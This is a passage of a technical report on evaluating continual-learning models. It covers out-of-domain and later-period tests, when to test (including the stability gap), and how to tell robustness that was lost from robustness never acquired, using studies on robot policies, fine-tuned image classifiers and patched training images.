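| L2P | 44.14 | 31.44 | 20.69 | 50.04 | 26.21 | 4.36 |
| S-Prompt++ | 11.94 | 15.16 | 3.64 | 27.71 | 29.57 | 13.50 |
| SLCA | 83.11 | 41.38 | 21.83 | 66.79 | 33.91 | 4.74 |
| SLCA with DoT | 87.92 | 52.93 | 32.39 | 66.83 | 34.52 | 5.10 |

RanPAC has the highest in-domain accuracy on both datasets, but its accuracy outside the training domain on DigitsDG is only 1.44%. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10%, so the model does far worse than if it simply couldn't tell them apart. It has probably learned to use the style as a clue to the class. If it learned 0 and 1 from MNIST and 2 and 3 from SVHN, it may label any digit that looks like SVHN as a 2 or a 3. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that RanPAC's detailed statistics capture the domain along with the class.

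Methods rank differently depending on the score used. On DomainNet, S-Prompt++ has less than half of SLCA's in-domain accuracy but almost three times its worst-domain accuracy. Rankings also depend on whether training covers one domain or several. L2P did worse than newer prompt methods when every task included images from all domains, but it was among the best prompt methods when each task had only one domain. Training on one domain also means training on fewer images, which could lower accuracy by itself, but most methods still did well within the training domain, so the missing domains must account for most of the drop in accuracy.

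Yan and colleagues' own method, DoT, creates artificial features that show how a class might look in the other domains, then retrains the classifier on them. It creates these by storing features from the middle layers of the network, which reflect style more than content, and combining them with the final-layer features of each class. On DigitsDG, DoT raises SLCA's out-of-domain accuracy by almost 12 points. The gain shrinks to about 7 points when both versions store only the variance of each feature instead of the full covariance. On DomainNet, the gain is 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

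#### Domains that no task has used

In these results, an "unseen" domain is one missing from the training data for the classes being tested. The model has usually trained on the same domain while learning other classes, which makes the domain's style a misleading clue to the class. Testing on a domain absent from all the tasks is different, and not necessarily harder.

Yan and colleagues ran this test on CORe50 by teaching ten tasks in ten different domains and keeping the eleventh for testing:

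| Method | Average over the ten training domains | Eleventh domain |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 55.38 | 69.72 |
| L2P | 55.41 | 53.43 |
| SLCA | 82.23 | 80.48 |
| SLCA with DoT | 84.74 | 83.14 |

RanPAC does 14 points better in the eleventh domain, which it has never seen, than in the familiar ones. The other three methods do slightly worse there, so the domain is not just easier. A more likely explanation is that the domain's style is not tied to any particular classes, so it does not mislead the model. RanPAC and L2P have almost identical averages over the familiar domains, but RanPAC leads by 16 points in the new one.

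A benchmark should therefore report the two kinds of unseen domain separately. A household robot that learned cups in the kitchen and books in the bedroom needs to recognise a cup in the bedroom, where the surroundings suggest a book. It also needs to recognise both in a house it has never entered. Repeating the test with a different domain held out each time would show how much the result depends on that choice.

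### Later photographs

Sketches and paintings are real images, but few deployed systems move suddenly from one to the other. Most face slower changes, as products, clothes and cameras evolve. CLEAR, which Lin, Shi and colleagues introduced in *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2021), measures the effect of such changes with photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. (This is a different group from the Lin and colleagues who proposed the likelihood ratio for task prediction.)

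Lin and colleagues sorted 7.8 million photographs by upload date and divided them into 11 periods with equal numbers of images. The earliest period has no labels and serves only for pretraining. Each of the other ten has 300 labelled images for each of 11 classes. Ten of the classes are things whose appearance changes over time, such as computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, and the eleventh is a background class. They used CLIP to select the best matches for each class and then had at least three people check each image.

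#### Testing on the next period

Continual learning benchmarks usually take training and test images from the same source. Applied to CLEAR, this means training on 70% of a period's labelled images and testing on the other 30%. But a model that finishes training at the end of 2006 will be used on photographs from 2007. Lin and colleagues therefore propose testing it on the next period:

next-period accuracy = [1/(N − 1)] Σᵢ R(i, i + 1)

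In CLEAR, the classes stay the same from one period to the next. R(i, j) is the accuracy on period j of the model trained up to period i, so the entries above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix (j > i) measure how accurately the model classifies later images. In a class-incremental benchmark, these entries are blank because the model has not learned the classes yet.

The table shows the results for models trained on 70% of the data from each period. Some started from scratch, while others used fixed features from a network pretrained on unlabelled data from the first period.

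| Method | From scratch: same period | Next period | Pretrained features: same period | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 76.6 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 77.8 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 90.7 |
| Replay (ER) | 77.3 | 75.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 |

Every method Lin and colleagues tested was more accurate on data from the same period than on data from the next, by 1.7 to 2.8 points for models trained from scratch and by 0.5 to 1.2 points for those using pretrained features. They conclude that ordinary test sets overstate the performance of systems meant for future data. A small part of the gap may come from the averaging. The same-period score includes the tenth model, which was trained on the most data, but the next-period score leaves it out because there is no later period to test it on.

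The smaller gap with pretrained features does not necessarily mean that they are more robust to change. For replay from scratch, the error rate rises from 22.7% to 24.4%, an increase of about 7%. With pretrained features, it rises from 8.3% to 9.1%, or about 10%. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of errors, but errors increase over time by a similar proportion with or without it.

One period is only about a year, and the effect grows over longer gaps. With pretrained features, the model trained on the first labelled period was about 90% accurate on images from that period but 82% accurate on images from the last, so its error rate nearly doubled. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because the model was not trained on anything new in between.

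#### Using all the labelled images

Testing on images from the next period removes the need to set aside 30% of the current period's images. Lin and colleagues' "streaming" protocol trains on all the labelled images from one period, tests on all those from the next, and then adds the test images to the training data. This raised replay's next-period accuracy from 75.6% to 78.1%.

That figure is higher than the 77.3% replay achieved on its own period under the ordinary protocol, but the streaming model had also trained on more data, so the difference does not show that later images are easier. To measure the effect of time, a tester has to compare the same model on both periods, as in 77.3% against 75.6%.

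The streaming protocol also has drawbacks. Every test image later becomes a training image, so no held-out images remain for measuring forgetting. Nobody can test the final model until new photographs arrive. A compromise would be to keep a small test set from each period permanently out of training.

CLEAR probably understates how much the world changes. An old photograph uploaded in 2013 counts as an image from 2013, which blurs the differences between periods. Selecting the images that CLIP matches most confidently to each class may also favour typical examples over the unusual new designs that would be hardest for a model to classify. CLIP is a poor choice of starting model for this benchmark because it was trained on web images collected after 2014 and used to help select the test set.

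A class-incremental version would need different classes in different periods, an extension that Lin and colleagues leave for later work. A model might learn buses from photographs taken in 2005 and cameras from photographs taken in 2009, then be tested on both in photographs from 2010. Low accuracy on buses could then be due to forgetting or to changes in buses since 2005. Testing the model on held-out photographs of buses from 2005 would help to tell these apart, because a model that still recognises the old buses has not simply forgotten the class.

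## Testing at the end, after every task or during training

Nearly all the studies described so far do more than test the final model once against a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs, although a common complaint is that continual learning benchmarks do only that. A single test at the end would poorly suit systems that people use while the systems are still learning new tasks. Kim and colleagues, for example, define open-world continual learning as requiring the model to classify learned classes and reject all others "at any time".

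### When the published studies test

In *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, Kim, Ke and Liu (2022) tested MORE after every task except the last, using the classes of all later tasks as unknowns. They reported the average AUROC, as well as the AUROC after the second-last task, the last point at which there were still classes the model had not yet been taught.

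Tran and colleagues probably tested LCA, their classifier-retraining method, on corrupted images only after the last task. They average clean accuracy over all steps, but their formula for corrupted images averages only over corruption types and severities. They also describe corrupting the whole CIFAR-100 test set, and a model can recognise all 100 classes only after the last task.

| Study | Unfamiliar inputs | Time of test | Changes in the unfamiliar set |
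|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues (OpenCIL) | outside datasets | after every task | same datasets, more images each time |
| Kim and colleagues (MORE), Aljundi and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues | classes of all later tasks | after every task except the last | shrinks |
| He and Zhu, Udayangani and colleagues | classes of the next task | after every task except the last | new classes each time |
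| Zhu and colleagues (PASS++), Kundargi and colleagues | corrupted images of learned classes | after every task | grows |
| Tran and colleagues (LCA) | corrupted images of all classes | probably only after the last task | none |
| Yan and colleagues | learned classes in other domains | mainly after the last task, with earlier tests used for forgetting | grows |
| Lin and colleagues (CLEAR) | photographs from the next period | after every period except the last | new images each time |

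Probably only LCA fits the complaint in full, and its corrupted images test recognition rather than rejection. OpenCIL fits half of it, because it keeps the same outside datasets but tests after every task. The studies that use later classes as unknowns never test rejection in the final model, which is almost the opposite problem.

### The last test and the average

Many papers test at every step but report only one or two numbers, usually the last result, the average or both. Which method is better can depend on which number is used, even for ordinary accuracy. In the ten-step CIFAR-100 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, BiC has a higher average incremental accuracy than iCaRL (55.20% against 53.50%) but a lower final accuracy (41.81% against 44.43%).

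The same happens with rejection. The table gives AUROCs and their spread over five runs from the MORE experiments on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. EEIL is another replay method.

| Method | After task 9 | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 72.10 ± 2.66 | 77.42 ± 0.45 |
| EEIL | 67.39 ± 3.44 | 78.89 ± 1.32 |
| HAT | 71.26 ± 1.93 | 79.57 ± 0.29 |
| MORE | 73.32 ± 2.80 | 81.67 ± 1.27 |

MORE scores best both on average and on the last test, after task 9. iCaRL ranks last on average, 1.47 points behind EEIL, but second on the last test, 4.71 points ahead of EEIL.

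All four methods do worse on the last test than on average. Forgetting may explain only part of this decline, since the remaining unknowns also become more similar to the learned classes.

Results from the last test also vary much more between runs. With 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, the spread between runs, averaged across the study's ten methods, is 6.6 points for the last test but only about 1 point for the average over all tests. This is probably because the last test has just five unknown classes, and the random class order determines which five. Every method learned the classes in the same orders, so the differences between methods may vary less than these spreads suggest. Even so, the last result alone is weak evidence for a small difference between methods.

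### A classifier that treats old and new tasks differently

Udayangani and colleagues (October 2026) designed a classifier to improve rejection when the model stores no images from earlier tasks. They freeze a pretrained vision transformer, adapt it to each task with prompts, and replace the linear classifier at the end.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The replacement, based on a design called a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), first passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions with evenly spaced centres. For a feature value z, the function centred at c gives:

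exp(−(z − c)² / (2(αs)²))

Here, s is the spacing between centres, and α controls the width of the curve. The classifier takes a weighted sum of these outputs for each class. A weight has little effect unless the feature is close to its centre, so learning a new task should change fewer of the weights that older tasks need.

This design reduced forgetting, but Udayangani and colleagues found that it still distinguished recent tasks from unknowns better than it did older tasks. They trained a model on four of five ImageNet-R tasks, then measured FPR95 separately for each learned task, using only that task's images as the known data. FPR95 was considerably higher for older tasks, which fits the low confidence on old classes that Miao and colleagues reported. A single FPR95 for all known images would not show which tasks cause the errors.

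Their task-adaptive version, TA-KAN, uses narrower curves for older tasks. In most of their experiments, α rises in equal steps from 0.5 for the first task to 1 for the last. If a feature lies one spacing away from a centre, the output is 0.61 when α is 1 and 0.14 when α is 0.5. An unknown image that roughly resembles an old class should therefore produce a weaker response. To choose the width for a test image, the model predicts the image's task by comparing its features with vectors called keys, learned along with each task's prompts.

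They also add "guidance", which multiplies the maximum softmax probability by a rescaled measure of the image's similarity to the closest key. This gives a lower "known" score to an image that resembles none of the learned tasks.

#### Results on bird species

The table shows their results on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, averaged over versions with 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

| Classifier | FPR95, last | FPR95, average | AUROC, last | AUROC, average |
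|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.67 | 59.17 | 78.76 | 82.40 |
| Linear with guidance | 67.03 | 60.81 | 79.06 | 82.54 |
| KAN | 63.48 | 56.00 | 81.96 | 85.16 |
| KAN with guidance | 58.46 | 54.13 | 82.75 | 85.83 |
| TA-KAN | 58.03 | 55.16 | 83.94 | 85.64 |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 55.83 | 52.18 | 84.39 | 86.18 |

The paper defines "last" as after the last task, but the rejection scores can't have been measured then, because there is no next task to draw unknowns from. For these scores, "last" almost certainly means after the second-to-last task.

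TA-KAN with guidance is best in every column, but the size of its advantage depends on when the model is tested. Compared with the ordinary KAN, it lowers FPR95 by 7.65 points on the last test and by 3.82 points on average. Without guidance, the reductions are 5.45 points on the last test and only 0.84 on average. A smaller average gain makes sense for a method designed to protect old tasks, since there are few of them early in the sequence. The paper's main results tables report only the last test.

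Some comparisons even change direction. Guidance appears to help the linear classifier on the last test, where FPR95 falls by 1.64 points, but to harm it on average, where FPR95 rises by the same amount. The separate results show that this conflict comes entirely from the version with five tasks:

| Tasks | Change in last FPR95 | Change in average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.94 | +4.51 |
| 10 | +0.15 | +2.27 |
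| 20 | −1.13 | −1.86 |

Five tasks give four tests. Average FPR95 rose by 4.51 points while the last result fell by 3.94, so FPR95 must have risen by an average of about 7 points over the first three tests. Guidance was therefore harmful for most of that sequence.

With 20 tasks, the ranking of TA-KAN and the KAN with guidance also depends on the measure. TA-KAN's AUROC is 1.19 points higher on the last test, but its average AUROC is 0.19 points lower. TA-KAN ranks higher on both measures with five tasks and lower on both with ten.

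Small differences like these may be noise, and the 0.19-point difference in average AUROC is best treated as a tie. Udayangani and colleagues ran each experiment three times but don't report the spread of results for CUB-200. On ImageNet-R, the standard deviation of the ordinary KAN's last FPR95 was 1.28 points with 5 tasks, 3.06 with 10 and 7.79 with 20.

### The course of the decline

Neither the last result nor the average shows how performance changed from task to task. Suppose one model's AUROC after each of five tasks is 86, 70, 68, 68 and 68%, and another's is 80, 76, 72, 68 and 64%. Both average 72%, but the first has stabilised and the second is still losing four points with every task. An operator planning to teach the model five more tasks would have good reason to prefer the first.

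Miao and colleagues plotted the AUROC of four detectors after every CIFAR-100 task, using iCaRL as the learner. Rejection AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling quickly throughout. The unknown inputs came from the same outside datasets each time, so a change in unknown classes can't explain the early drop in AUROC.

They conclude that forgetting has a more persistent effect on classification than on detection, because recovering a forgotten image's class is harder than telling the image from an unknown one. Another possible explanation is that accuracy and AUROC have different scales. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% with 10 classes and 1% with 100, but an AUROC of 50% with any number of classes. Accuracy therefore has further to fall, and it would probably decline as classes were added even if the model forgot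 nothing. For this reason, Kim and colleagues avoid calling the loss of accuracy on old tasks "forgetting".

A paper with no room to plot every step could report the first and last results alongside the average, which would at least show how far performance fell.

### Temporary drops during training

Testing after every task can still miss large failures between tests. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested models after every weight update. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply just after a new task began, then partly recovered before that task ended. They call this the stability gap.

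To measure it, they record the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any point after the model finished learning it, then average these minimums. Worst-case accuracy combines this average with accuracy on the current task. For a model on its k-th task:

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × current-task accuracy + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum accuracy

The table shows results for a replay method on Mini-ImageNet, split into 20 tasks of five classes. Its ordinary final average accuracy was 32.9%.

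| Updates between tests | Worst-case accuracy | Average minimum on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

These figures imply that accuracy on the earlier tasks was about 31% at the end of training, but had fallen almost to zero at some point on nearly all of them. The minimums can come from different moments, so the model did not necessarily do this badly on every earlier task at once. The minimums also include low results at the ends of tasks, so some of the difference may not be temporary.

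De Lange and colleagues found the gap in methods that use distillation or weight penalties as well as in replay, and it was larger when successive tasks were less alike. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites work that found the gap even when the model trained on all the earlier data along with the new. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it in systems that learn by trial and error, and *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) cites an example in large language models.

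These drops matter if people use the model while it is still learning, because it could fail on familiar inputs every time a new task begins. Users never encounter them if developers train a copy and switch to it only when training ends. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker with control over the training data could cause such drops on purpose.

#### Unfamiliar inputs during training

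It remains unclear whether rejection also has a stability gap. None of the rejection or corruption studies in the table of protocols reports tests between the end of one task and the end of the next. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* mentions that Harun and Kanan studied the gap in a setting that resembles out-of-distribution detection, but gives no AUROC or other rejection score from their work.

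The accuracy results don't show whether AUROC also drops during training. Suppose a model that knows cats and dogs starts to learn cows, and briefly labels every cat "cow". If it is confident in those labels, the cats still get high "known" scores, and AUROC may hardly change while accuracy falls sharply. If the update instead makes the model unsure about cats, AUROC could fall too.

A tester could measure AUROC during training, treating images from completed tasks as known and classes that the model never learns as unknown. The current task's classes should be left out of both groups because there is no clear moment during training when they stop being unknown. The same tests could include corrupted images from the completed tasks to see whether accuracy on them drops further or recovers more slowly than accuracy on clean images.

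### The cost of more frequent tests

More frequent testing takes more computing time, but the amount varies greatly between tests. The table lists the number of images a model must classify in one run of ten-task CIFAR-100. The times assume 4.6 milliseconds per image, roughly what Udayangani and colleagues measured for their vision transformer on an A100 graphics processor. A small network would be much faster.

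| Test | Last task only | Every task | Time for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images of learned classes | 10,000 | 55,000 | 4 minutes |
| Images of all later classes | none available | 45,000 | 3 minutes |
| 15 corruptions, one severity | 150,000 | 825,000 | 1 hour |
| 15 corruptions, five severities | 750,000 | 4,125,000 | 5.3 hours |

Rejection tests are quick enough to run after every task. Adding more detectors often takes little extra time, because many of them calculate their scores from the same outputs. Testing on all of a 10,000-image outside dataset every time adds 100,000 classifications in total, or about eight minutes.

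The obvious way to save time is to test fewer corruption severities after intermediate tasks. A tester could use one severity after each of the first nine tasks and all five after the last. This takes 1,425,000 classifications, about a third of the full number, and still shows whether the final model fails under severe corruption.

The tester can reduce the total further, to 885,000, by using only 1,000 images per corruption at the intermediate steps, spread evenly over the learned classes. The standard error for a single corruption is then at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to follow a trend but too large to rank methods that differ by a point.

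A tester who has to cut back should drop test steps last, especially the early ones. The first three tests use only 6,000 of the 55,000 clean images, so skipping them would save little, and OpenCIL's curves suggest that rejection changes most near the start. Saving a copy of the model after every task would let the tester add more corruptions later without repeating the training.

Testing after every update takes far longer. With 5,000 training images per task, batches of 128 and 20 passes through the data, each task has 800 updates. Testing all the learned classes after each one would take 44 million classifications, or about 56 hours. But in the Mini-ImageNet experiment, testing after every tenth update found a worst-case accuracy of 5.0%, almost the same as the 4.1% found by testing after every update. Testing after every tenth update from the second task onwards, with 500 known and 500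 unknown images per test, would take only 720,000 classifications, or just under an hour.

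## Separating lost robustness from robustness never acquired

Suppose a model has finished its last task and recognises only 25% of foggy pictures of cats and dogs, the classes in its first task. It may never have recognised them reliably in fog. It may have forgotten cats and dogs altogether, in which case it also fails on clear pictures. Or it may still recognise them in clear pictures but have lost an earlier ability to recognise them in fog. A model that was never robust needs more varied training images, while one that forgot its classes needs better protection of old tasks. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to measure accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, first when the model learns a task and again after the last task.

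### Two accuracy matrices

The simplest way to tell lost robustness from robustness never acquired is to keep a second accuracy matrix, with the same steps and tasks but shifted test images. The table extends the invented three-task run from the start of the report. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then shifted accuracy, in percent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 / 75 | | |
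| After task 2 | 70 / 45 | 85 / 70 | |
| After task 3 | 60 / 25 | 65 / 40 | 85 / 70 |

On task 1, the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy grew from 15 points to 35, an increase of 20. Over the same period, ordinary accuracy fell by 30 points and shifted accuracy by 50, which also differ by 20. The two differences are always equal. Let A(k, i) be the ordinary accuracy on task i after step k, S(k, i) the shifted accuracy, and T the last step. Then:

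growth of the gap = [A(T, i) − S(T, i)] − [A(i, i) − S(i, i)]

= [S(i, i) − S(T, i)] − [A(i, i) − A(T, i)]

= shifted forgetting − ordinary forgetting

Rearranging this splits the final result into its causes:

final shifted accuracy = initial ordinary accuracy − initial gap − ordinary forgetting − growth of the gap

For task 1, this is 90 − 15 − 30 − 20 = 25. The model was never fully robust, it forgot part of the task, and it lost some robustness as well. Here are three simpler invented cases that all end with a shifted accuracy of 40%:

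| | When learned | At the end | Initial gap | Ordinary forgetting | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never robust | 90 / 40 | 90 / 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgot the task | 90 / 80 | 50 / 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Lost robustness | 90 / 80 | 90 / 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The identity holds only if both kinds of forgetting are measured from the accuracy just after the model learned the task. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best accuracy at any earlier step, and the model may reach its best accuracy on ordinary and shifted data at different steps. Yan and colleagues' forgetting score for unseen domains averages over all domains, including the training one, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of forgetting either.

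The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also mislead when a model has forgotten almost everything. If the two accuracies fall from 90% and 60% to 5% each, the gap shrinks from 30 points to zero, but the model has not become more robust.

### A robot policy that forgets only under changed conditions

The clearest example of lost robustness comes from robotics. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for learning manipulation tasks in sequence, which has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite the robot picks up a bowl from different places, in Object it picks up different groceries, in Goal it carries out different actions in the same scene, and in LIBERO-10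 all of these vary.

For each suite, the policy learned the ten tasks one after another from demonstrations, with 10,000 weight updates per task. It stored 1,000 frames from each earlier task, and these made up half of every training batch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had already reported almost no forgetting with this setup. That result depended on the stored frames, since without them Pi0's success rate fell by 0.70 on Object and 0.56 on LIBERO-10.

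Ruiz and colleagues repeated the experiment, then tested the same tasks in LIBERO-Plus, which adds sensor noise or changes the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, starting position of the arm or wording of the instruction. The stored frames came only from ordinary scenes.

This forgetting score is the success rate on a task just after the policy learned it, minus the average success rate at all later steps. The reported score is the average over the ten tasks, counting the last task as zero. The identity still holds, but the growth of the gap is now an average over later steps. The table gives success rates as fractions, averages the results for changed scenes over all seven kinds of change, and adds the growth of the gap.

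| Suite | Initial success, ordinary | Initial success, changed | Initial gap | Ordinary forgetting | Forgetting under change | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.026 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.27 | −0.005 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.017 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.036 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The initial gaps come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives only three values for the four suites because it lists 0.27 once, although two suites have that value.

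Ordinary forgetting is close to zero, and negative values mean the policy improved on old tasks. Under changed conditions, success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. On Spatial, Object and Goal, the policy at first succeeded about two-thirds as often in changed scenes as in ordinary ones, then lost most of that success. On LIBERO-10, the initial gap is almost twice as large as its later growth, so the poor results there are mainly due to robustness the policy never acquired.

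#### Little left to lose

LIBERO-10 has by far the lowest forgetting under change, but its initial success in changed scenes was only 0.18. Even if success fell to zero immediately after each task, its score could not be much above 0.16. The last task counts as zero, so if it starts at about the average success rate, the highest possible score is nine-tenths of initial success. By this estimate, the policy lost about 85% of what it could lose on Spatial, 83% on Object and 99% on both Goal and LIBERO-10.

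Liu and colleagues describe the same floor effect in ordinary forgetting. With very few stored frames, all their policies forgot almost everything, so the scores mostly reflected how well each policy had initially learned the tasks. They therefore also discuss a normalised score.

The floor also affects comparisons between kinds of change. On Object, initial success was 0.87 under new lighting but 0.21 when the arm started in a different position. Forgetting can therefore be several times higher for lighting, even if the policy ends up failing equally often under both changes.

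#### The policy's internal features

Ruiz and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. On Spatial and Object, the policy still succeeded in changed scenes on largely the same tasks and at largely the same steps for all seven kinds of change. The average correlation between kinds of change was 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object, and controlling for success in ordinary scenes barely changed it. This suggests a common cause, because a specific weakness with camera angles, for example, would probably produce a different pattern.

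They then compared the network's features for the same frames just after it learned a task and at the end of the task sequence. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two sets of features have the same geometric structure. In the vision encoder, the alignment for ordinary and changed scenes differed by at most 0.02. Features that combine vision and language drifted slightly but consistently more for changed scenes. The difference was largest in the part of the network that produces movements, but the results there also varied most.

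The ordinary frames in this comparison came from runs of the final policy, while the changed frames came from runs of the policy just after it learned each task. Ruiz and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the difference. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the features for ordinary and changed scenes at the same step. The tasks and steps with the largest distances were again similar across the seven kinds of change, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 in the four suites.

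Finally, they used linear probes, which are linear models that predict a quantity from a network's features without changing the network. The probes predicted the position of the robot's hand or of the object it had to move. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position, and negative for anything worse.

Probes trained on ordinary scenes did badly on changed ones, with a median R² for the object's position of −1.32 on the combined features and −3.33 on the movement features. New probes trained on changed scenes recovered much of the information. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the network still represents where things are, but in a form that a readout trained on ordinary scenes can't use.

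The probes don't show that this mismatch caused the forgetting. For the object's position, the transferred probe was the worst of the three in 92.9% of the combinations of step and learned task. Just-learned tasks make up 10 of the 55 combinations in each suite, so the mismatch must also occur for many of them, when the policy still succeeded fairly often. A mismatch that grows as success falls would be stronger evidence that it causes forgetting.

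The study covers only one model, one replay setting and one random seed, and some combinations of task and change have as few as four test scenes.

Other training methods may avoid the loss. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on successive tasks by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, and updated only small added modules. With no stored data, forgetting ranged from −2.4 to 1.0 percentage points across three LIBERO suites, and success on held-out tasks rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. The held-out tasks were different tasks rather than changed versions of learned ones, so the result doesn't contradict that of Ruiz and colleagues. But it suggests that training in sequence need not make a policy generalize less well.

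#### From robots to image benchmarks

The size of the loss probably does not carry over to image classification. A robot can fail a whole task through one bad movement, so a moderate decline in its control can sharply reduce its success rate. If a task needs 20 correct movements in a row, a robot that makes each one correctly 98% of the time completes 67% of its attempts, but at 85% it completes only 4%. A classifier makes one decision per image, so its accuracy would probably decline more gradually.

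The robot also receives an instruction specifying the task. A class-incremental benchmark provides no such instruction, so keeping ordinary forgetting near zero is much harder there.

The result is still a good reason to test image classifiers with two matrices. Replaying ordinary images trains a model to recognise them, but does not require it to keep recognising the same classes in fog.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

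A single round of fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, can reduce an image classifier's robustness. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this effect, ImageNet-RIB, in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and photographs of objects in unusual positions. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured the change in its average accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant.

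The table compares vision transformers of the same size that differ in their pretraining. All had also been trained on ImageNet-1K before the experiment. The last column is the benchmark's score, which is the average change in accuracy on the variants left out of fine-tuning.

| First pretraining dataset | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7 | +1.3 |
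| ImageNet-21K | 57.8 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, two billion images | 61.5 | −38.1 |

The models pretrained on the most data were the most robust at the start and the least robust at the end. They had more robustness to lose, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet-21K model started less than four points below the LAION-2B model and lost far less.

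The size of the loss depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. With a different optimiser and a low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. With the original optimiser, a weight penalty (EWC) reduced the loss to 12.5 points, and training only the final layer reduced it to 2.0. Even with the gentler settings, Hwang and colleagues found that the models pretrained on the two largest datasets were the least robust after fine-tuning.

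The benchmark's score doesn't subtract any loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it can't separate lost robustness from forgetting. Another of their experiments allows that comparison. They took CLIP models, which classify images by comparing them with written class names, fine-tuned them on Stanford Cars, and tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the eight variants.

| Pretraining dataset | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Shifted accuracy, before and after | Ordinary forgetting | Shifted forgetting | Growth of the gap |
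|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 52.5 → 43.9 | 38.6 → 28.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 | +1.4 |
| LAION-2B | 66.6 → 6.8 | 48.7 → 4.8 | 59.8 | 43.9 | −15.9 |

The LAION-2B model forgot nearly everything. Its gap shrank from 17.9 points to 2.0 only because its accuracy on both kinds of image fell to almost zero. This failure differs from that of the robot policy, which kept its ordinary skills by replaying stored frames. The LAION-100M model lost similar amounts of accuracy on both kinds of image, so most of its decline is also ordinary forgetting.

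### A patch that does its damage later

Robustness can also depend on a flaw in the training images that has little effect at first. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, taught networks one class at a time and altered a small patch in the corner of one class's training images. They tested the networks on clean images. Clean images are the shifted ones here, because most of the training images for that class had the patch. (In ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, "OOD forgetting" instead means a fall in the AUROC for telling a learned task from unknown inputs.)

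In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 9 in order, using OWM, which restricts changes to the weights. They added a faint four-pixel patch to 90% of the training images of the digit 3. Just after learning that digit, the network recognised 92.85% of clean 3s, compared with 99.54% for a network trained without the patch. After the last digit, the two networks recognised 51.90% and 89.33% respectively. Their accuracy on the other digits was almost the same.

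Here the two sets of accuracies come from two networks tested on the same images, but the identity still applies. Accuracy fell by 40.95 points for the network trained with the patch and by 10.21 points for the one trained without it, so the gap grew by 30.74 points. A tester who saw only the network trained with the patch would probably attribute the whole decline to ordinary forgetting.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with one patched class. These are accuracies on clean images of that class, in percent:

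| Method | No patch: when learned, at the end | Patch: when learned, at the end | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWM (restricts weight changes) | 94.37 → 52.60 | 91.30 → 33.75 | 15.78 |
| AOP (restricts weight changes) | 98.78 → 60.10 | 91.92 → 27.70 | 25.54 |
| iCaRL (replay) | 95.52 → 68.88 | 92.72 → 55.12 | 10.96 |
| ER (replay) | 95.41 → 54.84 | 95.14 → 46.84 | 7.73 |
| GDumb (replay) | 96.40 → 74.38 | 93.18 → 65.95 | 5.21 |
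| DER++ (replay) | 97.34 → 85.20 | 96.76 → 80.82 | 3.80 |
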